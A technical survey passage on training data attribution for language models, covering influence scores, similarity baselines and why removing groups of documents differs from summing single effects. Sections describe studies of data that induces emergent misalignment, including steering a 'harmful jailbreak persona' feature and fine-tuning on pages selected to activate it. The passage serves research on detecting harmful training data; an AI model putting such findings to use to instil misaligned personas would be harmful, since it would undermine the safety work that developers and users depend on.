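vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y is the response in the dataset, y′ is the response that the model itself gives before fine-tuning, and a stands for the activations. The subtraction matters because a flattering response teaches little to a model that would have flattered the user anyway. A sample scores high only if it shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does.

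Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring samples from real chat datasets, then had a judge rate how strongly each model showed the trait, again from 0 to 100. They found that the vectors can identify data that will give a model the trait. However, a trait score differs slightly from a behavior rate, because an average of 10 could mean that one response in ten is extremely evil or that all of them are slightly unpleasant.

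A projection-difference score also fits the training test better than an influence score does. It uses only the model from before fine-tuning, so it predicts what the samples would add to that model. A high score is not evidence that the samples are needed, though. Projection-difference scores are simpler, but they became less reliable than influence-based ones when Kowal and colleagues trained on mistaken solutions to math problems, which have little to do with the trait they were measuring.

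### Web pages that activate misalignment features

The samples in these experiments were already conversations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on web pages of the kind used in pretraining, to see whether text that people wrote for other purposes could produce emergent misalignment.

They began with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret. For each of four models, they compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice and listed the features that were more active in the first. They picked about 30 candidates per model that seemed related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and similar themes, then added each feature's direction to the activations of the well-behaved version. About a fifth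 of the candidates caused misaligned responses. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

Next, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web pages by how strongly each page activated these features on average. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion posts. As a first check, they fine-tuned the relevant model on the 1,000 top-ranked pages for each of 23 features. The feature became more active in 21 cases, as expected, but this did not yet show that the model's behavior had changed.

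For the behavioral test, Vetter and colleagues chose three features and took the 50,000 top-ranked pages for each. One language model scored the pages for quality and for misaligned content, and another wrote a user question that each page could plausibly answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs and prepared them in two ways. In the reformatted version, a language model removed menus and other web page clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the synthetic version, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They repeated both procedures with random pages. The fine-tuned models answered eight questions 30 times each, and a response counted as misaligned only if the judge also found it coherent.

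These are the misalignment rates for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate, with the share of incoherent responses in parentheses:

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatted, top-ranked pages | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Reformatted, random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic, from top-ranked pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
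| Synthetic, from random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written pages do not reliably induce emergent misalignment, while synthetic pairs based on the same content do. Lower learning rates usually made the models trained on reformatted pages more coherent, but they also produced even less misalignment.

The misalignment rates for human-written text are low partly because the scoring rule never counts an incoherent response as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent responses, about 9% were misaligned after training on top-ranked pages and 11% after training on random ones. For Gemma 3, the shares were about 7% and 3%. Web text may therefore have some effect on the responses that remain coherent, but top-ranked pages did not consistently produce more misalignment than random ones.

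With synthetic pairs, training on the top-ranked pages produced misaligned responses more often than training on random pages, on both models. Pooled over two learning rates, 50 of 960 responses were misaligned, against 45 of 1,920 for random pages. The odds ratio was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this interval is too narrow, because it treats every response as independent when each condition had only eight questions and one training run. Only one of the four individual comparisons was statistically significant.

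The selected set also went through a filter that the control did not. Vetter and colleagues used a language model to filter 50,000 top-ranked pages down to 1,000 pairs, partly by how misaligned the content looked. They drew only 1,100 random pages and used all of them for training and evaluation. Some of the selected set's advantage may therefore come from the filtering rather than the ranking. Putting 50,000 random pages through the same steps would separate the two effects.

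They attribute most of the misalignment to the content of the selected pages, and the rest to the question-and-answer format and machine-written phrasing. The table supports this for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where synthetic pairs from random pages gave 3.8 of the 6.3 points. It is also unclear whether the format or the phrasing matters more, because no condition used human-written answers to real questions.

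The experiment does not show where the misaligned personas came from. The companies behind the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the million pages came from an open collection instead, and nobody knows which of them the models had seen. The personas also existed before the fine-tuning, since adding a single direction was enough to bring one out in a well-behaved model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs may simply attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. Testing whether such pages are needed for the persona to form would require removing them from the pretraining data and training the model again, which was beyond their budget.

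## Random, similarity and content-based comparisons

A random control shows whether a ranking does better than chance. Even if it does, the top-ranked documents may share a simpler property than influence, such as unusual length or explicit examples of the behavior that a keyword search would have found. To check this, researchers repeat the removal test with documents ranked by such a property.

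### Random removal, plain and matched

Deleting random documents controls for the effects of having less data and fewer training steps. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives each training seed its own random ordering of the documents and deletes the first b of them for a removal budget of b. The budgets run from 50 to 300, and the documents deleted at a small budget are also deleted at every larger one. Any trend over budgets therefore comes from deleting more documents, not from redrawing the set. Averaging over seeds reduces noise from both the random choice of documents and retraining. Results at neighboring budgets are correlated, though, so the six budgets are not six independent tests.

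A random set resembles the whole dataset, while a top-ranked set often doesn't. If the data mixes chat, code and math problems, an influence ranking for flattery will probably consist mostly of chat, and deleting any chat documents might reduce flattery. A matched control tests this. Researchers group the documents by source, topic or length and count how many top-ranked documents each group contains. They then draw the same number at random from the rest of that group. If M is the matched set, the selection advantage splits into two parts:

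B(D∖S) − B(D∖R) = [B(D∖S) − B(D∖M)] + [B(D∖M) − B(D∖R)]

The bracket with S measures the effect of the ranking within the groups, and the bracket with R measures the effect of the mix of groups. If the rate is 29% after random removal, 24% after matched removal and 22% after removal of the top-ranked documents, the selection advantage is −7 points, of which −5 comes from deleting mostly chat documents.

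Matching can also hide a correct result. If chat data does cause the flattery, a ranking with chat at the top is correct, but the matched control only tests whether the ranking also identifies the right chat documents, so it is best to report both controls. The properties worth matching depend on the data. Paulo and colleagues found that neither the length of a bad-advice example nor the model's loss on it predicted much about its effect. Even the plain control can be hard to beat, and no method beat it for the assistant habits that Lee, Rosser and colleagues tried to remove.

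### Word overlap

BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query. In a removal test, the query is the text of example responses that show the behavior. One common version is

BM25(q, d) = Σ_w n_q(w) · IDF(w) · n_d(w) / [n_d(w) + k₁(1 − b + b|d|/L)]

where n_q(w) and n_d(w) count how often the word w occurs in the query and the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants. The denominator gives repeated words diminishing returns and penalizes long documents. IDF(w) gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 9.2, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

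BM25 is a harder baseline to beat for some behaviors than for others. If the behavior is telling people that their feelings are valid, BM25 will find documents with that phrase, and an influence ranking that doesn't outperform it is no more useful than a keyword search. Harmful advice has no fixed vocabulary, so beating BM25 there is less impressive.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how much similarity and influence rankings overlap. They had six small language models continue 100 short prompts. For each continuation, they ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by EK-FAC influence scores. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%. When they used gradients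 without a curvature correction instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was only 1%.

The agreement was also asymmetric. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, but only 28% of the top 100 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000. So documents that share many words with a response tend to have fairly high influence scores, while many high-influence documents share few words with it. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 as a low-compute first filter before computing influence, though this would discard many documents that would have ranked near the top by influence.

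None of this shows which ranking better identifies the documents that caused the behavior, because Anders and colleagues did not retrain any models. Two rankings can agree on documents that had no effect, or do equally well in a removal test despite disagreeing, if each lists a different half of a set of interchangeable documents. Overlap is still worth calculating before a removal test, because if the influence and BM25 sets share 80% of their documents, retraining compares only the remaining 20%, and a small difference in the behavior rate is almost inevitable.

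### Checking rankings against known sources

Judging the rankings themselves requires knowing which documents taught the model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) determined this by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, then trained one model on all the data and another, from the same initial weights, on only the sentences without that property. For the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property.

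Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two, which cancels most of the influence due to what the two test sentences have in common. Their models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering out training sentences with words like "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

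Among the ten sentences with the highest influence scores, up to 86% had the relevant property for sentences like "There are few cars", compared with at most 51% for negative contexts and for a rule about questions, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, roughly tied with the best influence method on questions, and did worse on the other two constructions. Its perfect score on reflexives is unsurprising because the two sentences in a reflexive pair can differ in a single word, and sentences containing that word mostly have the property.

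On facts, such as which city is a country's capital, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and BM25 did worse. But the facts were also harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, from around 20%, so the model had either learned many of the facts from other sentences or guessed them from general patterns.

A low percentage here does not prove that the ranking is wrong, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence with the property, but they did not delete the top-ranked sentences without it and retrain, which would show whether those sentences mattered. They also used one random seed for each model.

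Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They varied one feature of the dataset at a time. With one document per fact, the gradient-based method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, less than 10% of the right ones were in its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, which were worded like the test question but described an unrelated function, reduced TRAK's score to zero. BM25 still did well because each function had a unique name. Similarity between the model's final-layer representations did badly throughout.

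Yu and colleagues blame two details of how the gradient methods calculate scores. One is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The other is the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss, and the gradient on the right belongs to a loss based on log-odds. At p = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundred times smaller than the log-odds gradient. A fine-tuned model assigns high probability to the facts it has learned, so the tokens that state them barely affect the score. Using the log-odds gradient and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

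Changing the loss also helped in a removal test on FTRACE, an older benchmark of factual statements. Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far factual accuracy fell. At the largest removal budget, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. So if an influence ranking loses to BM25, the cause may be how the researchers computed the scores.

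### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A ranking by embedding similarity can therefore find paraphrases that share few words with the examples. It tests whether attribution adds anything to a search for documents that resemble the behavior:

1. Collect example responses that show the behavior, using prompts that the evaluation does not use. The influence ranking should use the same examples, so that neither method has more information.
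2. Choose which text to embed (the prompt, the response or both) and make the same choice for the examples and the training documents.
3. Embed everything and scale each vector to length 1.
4. Score each training document by its average cosine similarity to the examples, and rank the documents.
5. Delete the same number of documents as in the influence condition and the random control, then retrain and measure the behavior rate as in any removal test.

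Averaging in step 4 favors documents close to the center of the examples. If the behavior takes several distinct forms, scoring each document by its highest similarity to any one example may work better. One can also embed responses without the behavior and subtract their average vector from the average for responses with it. This removes much of what the two groups share, such as topic, just as the contrast between good and bad responses does for influence scores.

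The choice in step 2 can determine the result. Suppose the behavior is complying with harmful requests. A ranking based on prompts will put harmful requests at the top whether the training response complies or refuses, and deleting the refusals could make the model less safe. A ranking based on responses separates compliance from refusal but may miss short answers that are harmful only in context.

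In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained language models on thousands of invented encyclopedia articles, asked questions about them, and used embeddings to search for the article behind each answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding model put a correct article in the top ten 4% of the time when they embedded only the answer, and 33% of the time when they embedded the question too. When they disguised the questions by swapping in unrelated words, the rates were 37% for the answer alone and 13% for both. Whether embedding the question helps or hurts therefore depends on whether its wording points to the right documents. Li and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their figures do not show whether including the question works better in a removal test.

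The choice of text matters for gradient rankings too. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests whether they can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. LESS ranked one group of unsafe examples perfectly when gradients were computed on held-out examples from the same unsafe datasets, but its ranking was no better than random when they were computed on the trained model's own unsafe responses. Paulo and colleagues did get useful rankings from a model's own responses, but they contrasted better and worse answers to the same prompt.

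### Classifiers and judges

Ranking documents with a content classifier or an LLM judge tests whether reading them would have been enough to find the ones that drive the behavior. For a fair comparison, the judge that ranks the documents should use the same definition of the behavior as the judge that measures the rate. On a coarse scale, thousands of documents may tie at the top score, and the removal budget then covers only an arbitrary subset of them. The probability that the model assigns to its verdict gives a finer score. Paulo and colleagues used this probability for WildGuard, a safety classifier that labels all their bad advice unsafe.

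WildGuard distinguished bad advice from good almost perfectly, and more accurately than influence scores did, but it was no better at choosing which documents to delete. For preference data, Goodfire's experiments compare a probe with both a judge and a gradient-based filter.

A classifier has a clear advantage when some documents resemble the behavior without exhibiting it. Jiao and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to their ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above everything else, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average score of WildGuard, a classifier, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The score for similarity between the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.99 to 0.59, and the score for LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37, as both methods ranked many of the refusals as if they were unsafe.

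### Removal tests with a similarity comparison

Few published removal tests measure a behavior rate and also include an embedding comparison. Jiao and colleagues ran one on the version of their data without added refusals. They deleted the top 30 documents according to each of four rankings, retrained, and had GPT-4o score responses to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. The rankings came from hidden-state similarity, WildGuard, LESS and GradSafe, which compares each document's gradients with those of known unsafe examples. These are the percentages of responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the worst score, one column for each source of unsafe examples:

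| Documents removed | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 by hidden-state similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 by GradSafe | 30.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30 by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| All unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Hidden-state similarity had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, and far better than LESS, but removing the documents that LESS ranked highest worked better. It gave the lowest rate of the four rankings on all three datasets, and did so again with two smaller models. If the rankings were equally good and the nine comparisons independent, the chance of LESS having the lowest rate every time would be about one in 260,000.

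The individual numbers are much less trustworthy. Deleting 30 documents, nearly all of them unsafe, apparently raised the JailbreakBench rate from 60% to 74%. On ToxicChat, deleting LESS's top 30 lowered the rate more than deleting all 97 unsafe examples. LESS may have found harmless-looking documents that weaken safety, like those that He, Xia and Henderson studied, but retraining noise could also produce gaps of this size. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of sampling responses, which doesn't reduce retraining noise. They also had no random control, so the selection advantage is unknown for every ranking in the table.

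Jiao and colleagues' tests on facts show a similar gap between finding the documents that support a fact and finding those that affect the model's answers. On FTRACE, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting documents in its top 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, while LESS placed only 4% there. After retraining without the top ten documents, the model still gave 39% of the facts correctly when BM25 had chosen the documents and 29% when LESS had. LESS's documents seem to have mattered more, even though most of them did not state the fact. But the test had no random control or check on general ability, so removing them may simply have damaged the model more. The test also used only facts that the original model had answered correctly in every sample, so some decline was likely after any retraining.

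In a second test, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts by replacing names, such as Microsoft with Google, to make word overlap less useful. They removed the top ten documents for each name, retrained the models and measured how often they repeated the false facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 27% with BM25, 20% with hidden-state similarity, 23% with LESS and 1% with the cosine similarity of gradients. On this model, gradient cosine similarity therefore beat both simple similarity methods by a wide margin, but LESS, which also uses gradients, did worse than hidden-state similarity.

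Simple similarity did better at choosing training data. Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning examples for tests of knowledge, math and reasoning. A weighted form of hidden-state similarity scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9, LESS scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2, and random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. LESS did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests and used nearly twice as much compute as the similarity method.

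### Embeddings trained for attribution

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an embedding model called AirRep to predict the effects of training data, whereas ordinary embedding models learn to group texts by meaning. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples. AirRep then learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a particular example. It gives the most weight to the few documents in a subset that are most relevant to that example.

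Sun and colleagues evaluated AirRep using the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses of models trained on random subsets of the data. Averaged over four datasets and multiplied by 100, the score was 26.2 for AirRep, 18.5 for the best gradient method and 7.7 for GTE-Small, the ordinary embedding model they had built AirRep from. GTE-Small scored below 2 on three of the datasets, but on SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe responses, it scored 26.8, the same as the best gradient method.

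That exception matters because many removal tests concern harmful responses. On such data, an ordinary embedding ranking may rival a gradient-based one, so beating random removal would not show that gradients were necessary. But these scores measure losses on fixed texts after training on random subsets, so they are only indirect evidence about a behavior rate.

AirRep learned from the results of retraining, so it should be treated as another attribution method rather than a similarity control. GTE-Small without that training can serve as the control. If it matches an influence ranking in a removal test, resemblance to the example responses was enough to choose the documents.

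## Why removing many documents differs from the sum of single removals

A removal test deletes hundreds or thousands of documents at once, while an influence score estimates the effect of a tiny change in one document's weight. The first-order prediction for a removal test is the sum of these scores, which is accurate only if each document's effect stays the same when the others are gone. Documents that teach the same behavior break this condition, and a good attribution method will place many of them at the top of its ranking.

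### The curvature that leaves with the documents

The derivation is easier with the total loss over the dataset than with the average, and the predictions come out the same. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters and H the Hessian of the total loss at θ̂, including any penalty on the size of the parameters. For a set S of documents, let g_S be the sum of their gradients at θ̂ and H_S the sum of their Hessians. Adding up the influence scores amounts to predicting that removing S changes the parameters by

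H⁻¹ g_S

and therefore changes f by ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_S.

Retraining without S minimizes a different function, the total loss minus the loss on S. The gradient of the total loss is zero at θ̂, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is −g_S, and its Hessian is H − H_S. Newton's method replaces a function with the quadratic that has the same gradient and Hessian at the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. One Newton step from θ̂ changes the parameters by

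(H − H_S)⁻¹ g_S

The formulas differ only in H_S, the removed documents' share of the curvature. Curvature measures how strongly the training data resist changes to the parameters in each direction. Deleting documents removes both their gradient, g_S, and their curvature, H_S. The first-order prediction accounts for the lost gradient but still uses the curvature of the full training set.

In a direction where S supplies a share ρ of the curvature, the Newton step is roughly 1/(1 − ρ) times the first-order prediction. A random 20% of the documents supplies about 20% of the curvature in every direction, so the prediction is too small by a factor of about 1.25. A set of similar documents might supply 90% of the curvature in the one direction that controls the habit, which would make the factor 10. The first-order prediction is therefore likely to be worse for the top-ranked documents than for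 the random control.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, used the Newton step to study this error. The step is exact when the loss is quadratic. Otherwise it is approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the gap between the Newton step and the influence function estimate grows for logistic regression on random inputs. Once the number of removed examples k exceeds the number of parameters, the gap grows roughly as k^1.5 for an average random set and as k² for the worst possible set, so doubling k multiplies the gap by about 2.8 or 4, respectively. Their proof assumes far more examples than parameters, so these rates are at best a rough guide for language models.

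### Ten copies of one document

Suppose the model is a single number θ, and a larger θ means a stronger habit. Ten identical documents each have the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ toward 1. A ridge penalty of ½θ² pulls it back toward 0, much as a short fine-tuning run keeps a model near its starting checkpoint. The total loss is

5(θ − 1)² + ½θ²

The objective's derivative is 10(θ − 1) + θ, which is zero at θ = 10/11, or about 0.909. The Hessian is 11, with 10 coming from the documents and 1 from the penalty. At this θ, the gradient of each document's loss is θ − 1 = −1/11.

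The predicted change from removing all ten is the sum of their gradients, −10/11, divided by 11. This gives −10/121, a drop of about 0.083. But the removal leaves only the penalty, so θ falls to 0, a drop of 0.909, which is eleven times the predicted drop. The Newton step gives the true drop because H − H_S = 1, which makes the step −10/11.

With five copies removed, the predicted drop is 5/121, or 0.041. Retraining on the other five gives θ = 5/6, a drop of 0.076, which is 1.8 times the prediction.

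Better estimates for single documents would not solve the problem. Retraining without one copy gives θ = 9/10, so the exact effect of a single removal is a drop of 1/110, or about 0.009. Ten times that is 0.091, a tenth of the true joint effect. Removing the copies one after another lowers θ by 1/110, 1/90, 1/72 and so on, up to 1/6 and 1/2. The last removal accounts for more than half of the total drop, although all ten documents are identical.

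Two general formulas describe such copies. Let h be the leverage of one copy, meaning the share of the curvature that it supplies in its own direction. Here h = 1/11. For c copies, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton estimate for a test prediction is the first-order prediction divided by 1 − ch, which gives the factor of 11. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, compare the joint effect in linear regression with the exact effect of removing one copy. The ratio is

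c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

which is 100 in the example. Both formulas grow without limit as ch approaches 1, when the copies are all that holds the parameter in place. If another 1,000 documents of different content also constrained θ, ch would be about 0.01, and adding up the scores would be almost exactly right. What matters is the share of the relevant curvature that the removal takes away, more than the number of documents.

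Real training sets rarely contain ten exact copies of a document, but they often contain hundreds of documents that influence a model's behavior in the same way. Each can have a low score because the others would maintain the behavior if it were removed, so redundancy affects the scores as well as the outcome of a removal test.

### When the sum is too large

The sum can also overstate the effect, because some documents affect the behavior only in combination. In the earlier Pavo example, the model rhymed in 40% of its replies, but only when trained on both the descriptions of Pavo's rhyming and the documents naming the model Pavo. Removing either group lowers the rate by 40 points, to zero. Adding the two effects predicts a fall of 80 points, but removing both groups also lowers the rate by only 40.

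A stronger form of this is what Hu and colleagues call cancellation, where removing a set has less effect than removing only part of it. Suppose instead that the model rhymes in 10% of its replies before fine-tuning, and that the descriptions stress that no assistant except Pavo ever rhymes. A model trained on these descriptions without learning that it is Pavo might rhyme in only 5% of its replies. Removing the naming documents would then lower the rate from 40% to 5%, while removing the descriptions would lower it to 10%. Removing both would also lower it to 10%, which is a smaller drop than from removing the naming documents alone.

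Hu and colleagues prove that cancellation can happen even in linear regression, between the two examples with the largest single effects. Koh and colleagues built artificial data on which the first-order prediction and the Newton step have opposite signs for some sets. So the sum is not a guaranteed lower bound, although it was usually too small in their experiments on real data.

The error also reverses direction when researchers add documents instead of removing them, as in the add-back version of the top-k training test. Adding ten more copies in the ridge example raises θ from 10/11 to 20/21. This gain of 0.043 is smaller than the first-order prediction of 0.083 because the second ten copies mostly repeat the information in the first ten.

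Documents' scores can add up to a small sum even when some have large effects in opposite directions. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) took 100 random groups, each with 10% of a set of handwritten digits, and split every group into two clusters by how its members would shift the parameters. In one group they examined closely, the two clusters had opposite effects on the test loss for several of the digits. Across three kinds of model, the first-order prediction tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more. It would be sensible for a removal test to report the spread of scores in the deleted set along with their sum.

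### Why the highest scores may not form the most influential set

The k documents with the highest scores are the best k to remove if effects add up, but they may not be otherwise. Suppose f = u + v + w, where each parameter has its own ridge penalty, as θ did above. Documents A and A′ are identical and pull u toward 1. Document B pulls v toward 0.5, and document C pulls w toward 0.5. Training gives u = 2/3 and v = w = 1/4.

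Removing B or C alone lowers f by 0.25. Removing A alone lowers it by only 0.17, because A′ is still there. The influence scores rank the documents in the same order, so a test that removes the two top-ranked documents would remove B and C and lower f by 0.50. Removing A and A′ instead would lower it by 0.67.

Hu and colleagues use "most influential subset selection" for the task of finding the set of examples whose removal has the largest effect, and "amplification" for the extra effect of removing similar examples together. Trying every set is infeasible, since a dataset of 5,900 documents has about 17 million pairs and about 10³¹ sets of ten. Hu and colleagues show that ranking by influence scores can fail even when only one example is removed, because the score omits the factor 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, and so underrates high-leverage examples such as outliers. *Approximations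 to worst-case data dropping* (2024) also finds that such shortcuts can fail on natural data, with no adversary and only a small fraction of the data removed.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, measured how much ignoring overlap hurts when choosing documents to train on. They selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest influence scores gave an average result of 57.3, while random selection gave 63.0. On grade-school math, the results were 19 for the highest-scoring examples and 47 for random selection. When they chose examples one at a time and penalized overlap with those already chosen, the average rose to 66.9. In smaller experiments on images, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which supports redundancy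 as the explanation. These results are about adding data, where near-copies take up places that more useful examples could fill, but in a removal test, near-copies are often the documents one most needs to delete together.

Removing the top k documents therefore measures only the effect of removing that particular set. If the behavior rate falls by three percentage points, removing another set of the same size might lower it by far more.

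### From the measurement function to the rate

So far the trouble has been mostly in predicting the parameters, but the measurement function f can be curved as well. If removal shifts the parameters by δ, a second-order expansion gives

f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

where H_f is the Hessian of f. Heo and colleagues point out that if δ is a sum of shifts from individual documents, the squared term contains a product for every pair of documents. The influence scores use only the gradient of f, so they leave these products out.

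Heo and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, the sign of a pair's product depends on the labels. When the target is a loss, adding two similar examples with the same label helps less than the sum of their individual effects. Adding two similar examples with different labels helps more than the sum, because together they show where the decision boundary is. In a language model, the different-label case might correspond to two nearly identical requests, one harmful and refused, the other harmless and answered.

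A further conversion turns f into the behavior rate, and it breaks additivity even if f changes by exactly the predicted amount. Let f be the log-odds of the behavior on a single prompt, so that the rate is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). At f = 3 the rate is 95%. Suppose five groups of documents each lower f by exactly 0.6 when removed, whatever else is missing:

| Groups removed | Log-odds | Behavior rate | Fall from the last removal |
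|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95.3% | |
| 1 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 1.8 | 85.8% | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 1.2 | 76.9% | 9.0 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 12.3 points |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 14.6 points |

Multiplying the drop from the first removal by five predicts a total drop of 18 percentage points, but the actual drop is 45. Starting from 50%, the same method overestimates the drop. The next removal lowers the rate by 14.6 points, and five times that is 73, which is more than the whole rate. A behavior that a model shows almost always can therefore seem to change little at first, even when every removal has the same effect on the log-odds.

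With many prompts, converting log-odds to rates can also change which set appears to have the larger effect. Suppose that removing set S lowers the log-odds by 1 on a prompt where they were 5, while removing set T lowers them by 0.5 on a prompt where they were 0. S has twice the effect on the average log-odds, but it lowers the rate on its prompt by only about 1 percentage point, compared with about 12 for T. The mean log-likelihood of example responses is even less closely related to the rate than log-odds are.

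### The question that influence functions answer

Fine-tuning usually stops before it reaches the minimum that the derivation assumes, at parameters θˢ where the gradient of the total loss, ∇L(θˢ), is not zero. A Newton step on the remaining documents is then

(H − H_S)⁻¹ [g_S − ∇L(θˢ)]

The ∇L(θˢ) term, which influence scores omit, is the effect of training for longer, so it would move the parameters even if S were empty.

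*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because influence functions estimate what would happen if training continued from the finished model, while retraining begins from the original initialization and may reach a different solution. The proximity gap comes from the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal, which penalizes moving away from θˢ. The non-convergence gap is the effect of extra training just described. The other two parts are approximation errors: linearization error, from replacing a curve with its slope, and solver error, from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

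To separate the gaps from the errors, Bae and colleagues define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a set S, it gives the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) Σ_{i in S} ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on document i has moved from its output at θˢ, and λ is the constant added to the diagonal. The solution is a model that fits the documents in S worse while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible. If S is empty, the solution is θˢ, however early training stopped.

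Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for removing single examples from a set of handwritten digits with the results of retraining and with the PBRF. Across five neural networks, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from the original initialization, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. The training noise that Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe may also explain some of the poor match with retraining.

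This only partly excuses the errors of first-order predictions in a removal test. The test retrains from the starting checkpoint, so the gaps still count as errors there. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of one network's training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. So the sum of single-removal predictions can be inaccurate even for the question that influence functions are best suited to answer.

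*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues) adds that influence functions also ignore the optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions over others that are equally good, and the fact that training can have several stages. Methods that trace a document's effect through the training steps can account for both, but they are hard to scale.

### Repairs and their limits

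The most direct fix is to use the Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that people rarely do so at scale because every new set S needs a new inverse, while the first-order formula uses one inverse for all sets. This matters less for a removal test, which involves only a few sets. One could refit the curvature approximation on the remaining documents. But the constant on the diagonal would then limit the estimate in the directions where the loss on those documents has little curvature, and the step would still start from the finished model.

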